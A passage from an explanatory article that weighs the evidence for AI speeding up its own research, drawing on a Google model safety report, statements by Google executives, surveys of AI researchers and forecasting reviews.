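Their argument is weaker for loops that run inside a few companies. An AI developer can start using a new model for its own research on the day training ends, without waiting for a regulator's approval or for a profession to retrain. The investment loop is somewhere in between. It depends on customers adopting AI, but AI companies' revenue rose sharply in 2026 even though most firms had barely reorganized their work.

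For AI research itself, Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason for doubt. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Such results can go out of date within months, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

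Chip design falls on both sides of that divide. Engineers can check a circuit with simulations and proofs, so AI should do well at improving it. Choosing a chip architecture for the models people will run three years later is much more open-ended, and a mistake may not become obvious until the chips are in use.

### What Google says about its own progress

People inside AI companies can see how much AI helps with their work, but they don't always agree. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's most capable model at the time, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

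A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that Google surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists. It also reports that AI had written more than 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to edit about 88 percent of changes. The share of changes that the company handed entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. People were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and finding out why a training run had gone wrong.

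The company also tracks Gemini's progress with an index based on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after the start of April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30 percent faster, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

Six months of noisy data isn't enough to distinguish a 30 percent speed-up from none, so a finding of "no significant acceleration" doesn't rule out acceleration. Attributing AI progress to computing power also doesn't show that an indirect loop is at work. Google can buy chips with revenue from search advertising, and only the spending funded by AI revenue, or by investment that AI attracts, belongs to the investment loop.

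Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave the Financial Times a different emphasis. According to Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*, he attributed the recent jump in capabilities and faster releases to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he gave no figure for the size of the effect. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he also gave much of the credit to investments and bets made six or seven months earlier, and said there had been no sudden change.

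The two accounts may be compatible. The October report is about Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about four models, including one released in November. AI can also help with many parts of the work without speeding up the whole process much. But Kavukcuoglu had a reason to sound optimistic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI in 2026, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026), and worries about that plan had recently cut its market value by half a trillion dollars in a day. Companies also have some reason to report low risks in safety documents. The October report still deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's remarks because it includes measurements.

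Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the company was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement. In the same interview, described in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, he said that Google's current computing power depends on decisions he made in 2024, and that everyone in the industry wishes they had planned for twice as much. That two-year delay is close to the estimated time for one pass through the investment loop.

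Pichai also said Google's cloud business was giving up revenue so that the company's AI researchers could have more chips. He thought some scarcity was useful because it encourages researchers to look for more efficient algorithms. If so, slow chip supply might speed up the direct loop a little, though probably not enough to make up for the experiments that researchers can't run.

### Surveys of AI researchers

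In October 2026, Gladstone AI, which advises on AI security, published interviews with researchers from companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most expected recursive self-improvement to emerge within three to 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* says they were predicting when it would begin in full. Those are very different claims, since AI already helps to build its successors.

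Larger surveys have more precise questions, but their answers are older. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, cites several. The most recent large one covered thousands of AI researchers in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2025. The median estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. For the full automation of labour, the median moved from 2164 to 2116.

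The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is more likely to mean that many researchers hadn't compared the two questions than that they expect society to adopt AI extremely slowly, as Kapoor and his co-authors might predict. Sarma and colleagues report that different wording can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. A 2023 survey is also weak evidence of what the same people would answer now that AI can do long programming tasks and prove major theorems.

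Other methods give much earlier dates. When the review came out in early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly pointed to the 2030s. All these methods had moved towards earlier dates, and that shift is more informative than any single date. But few of the field's forecasts have known outcomes yet, so nobody can tell which forecasters are reliable. People with similar training at the same organization often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

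These surveys also ask when AI will reach some level of ability, and the answers don't show which loop respondents expect to get it there. Someone who expects AI to outperform people at everything by 2035 might be counting on better algorithms, bigger data centres or both.

### How independent the judgements are

The experts rely on the same evidence more than their disagreements suggest. Forethought's 50 percent estimate for software draws on Epoch AI's measurements of the returns to software research. Erdil and Barnett draw on the same measurements when they say that a software-only acceleration would be about as likely as not if thinking were the only input, which is why the two figures agree.

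Forethought, Davidson's 2023 simulation and the growth condition all ultimately base their high estimates of the returns to chip research on the history of Moore's law, so together they provide roughly one piece of evidence. If chip researchers have received too much credit for advances made elsewhere, all three estimates are too high.

Both sides even share the argument for chip production. Forethought cites a 2023 paper that Erdil co-wrote to support the claim that an economy of robots could accelerate. If feedback from software and chip technology is too weak, the gradual scenario looks a lot like Erdil and Barnett's general automation explosion.

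Their judgements about the order of automation are more independent, and new evidence can test them fairly soon. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider any plans based on slow progress once AI does more than half of AI research. If AI companies reach that point while people still do nearly all the ordinary work in the economy, it will be strong evidence against the order Erdil and Barnett expect. The pace of software progress afterwards, especially at a company whose chip supply is growing slowly, would show how much the direct loop depends on the indirect ones.
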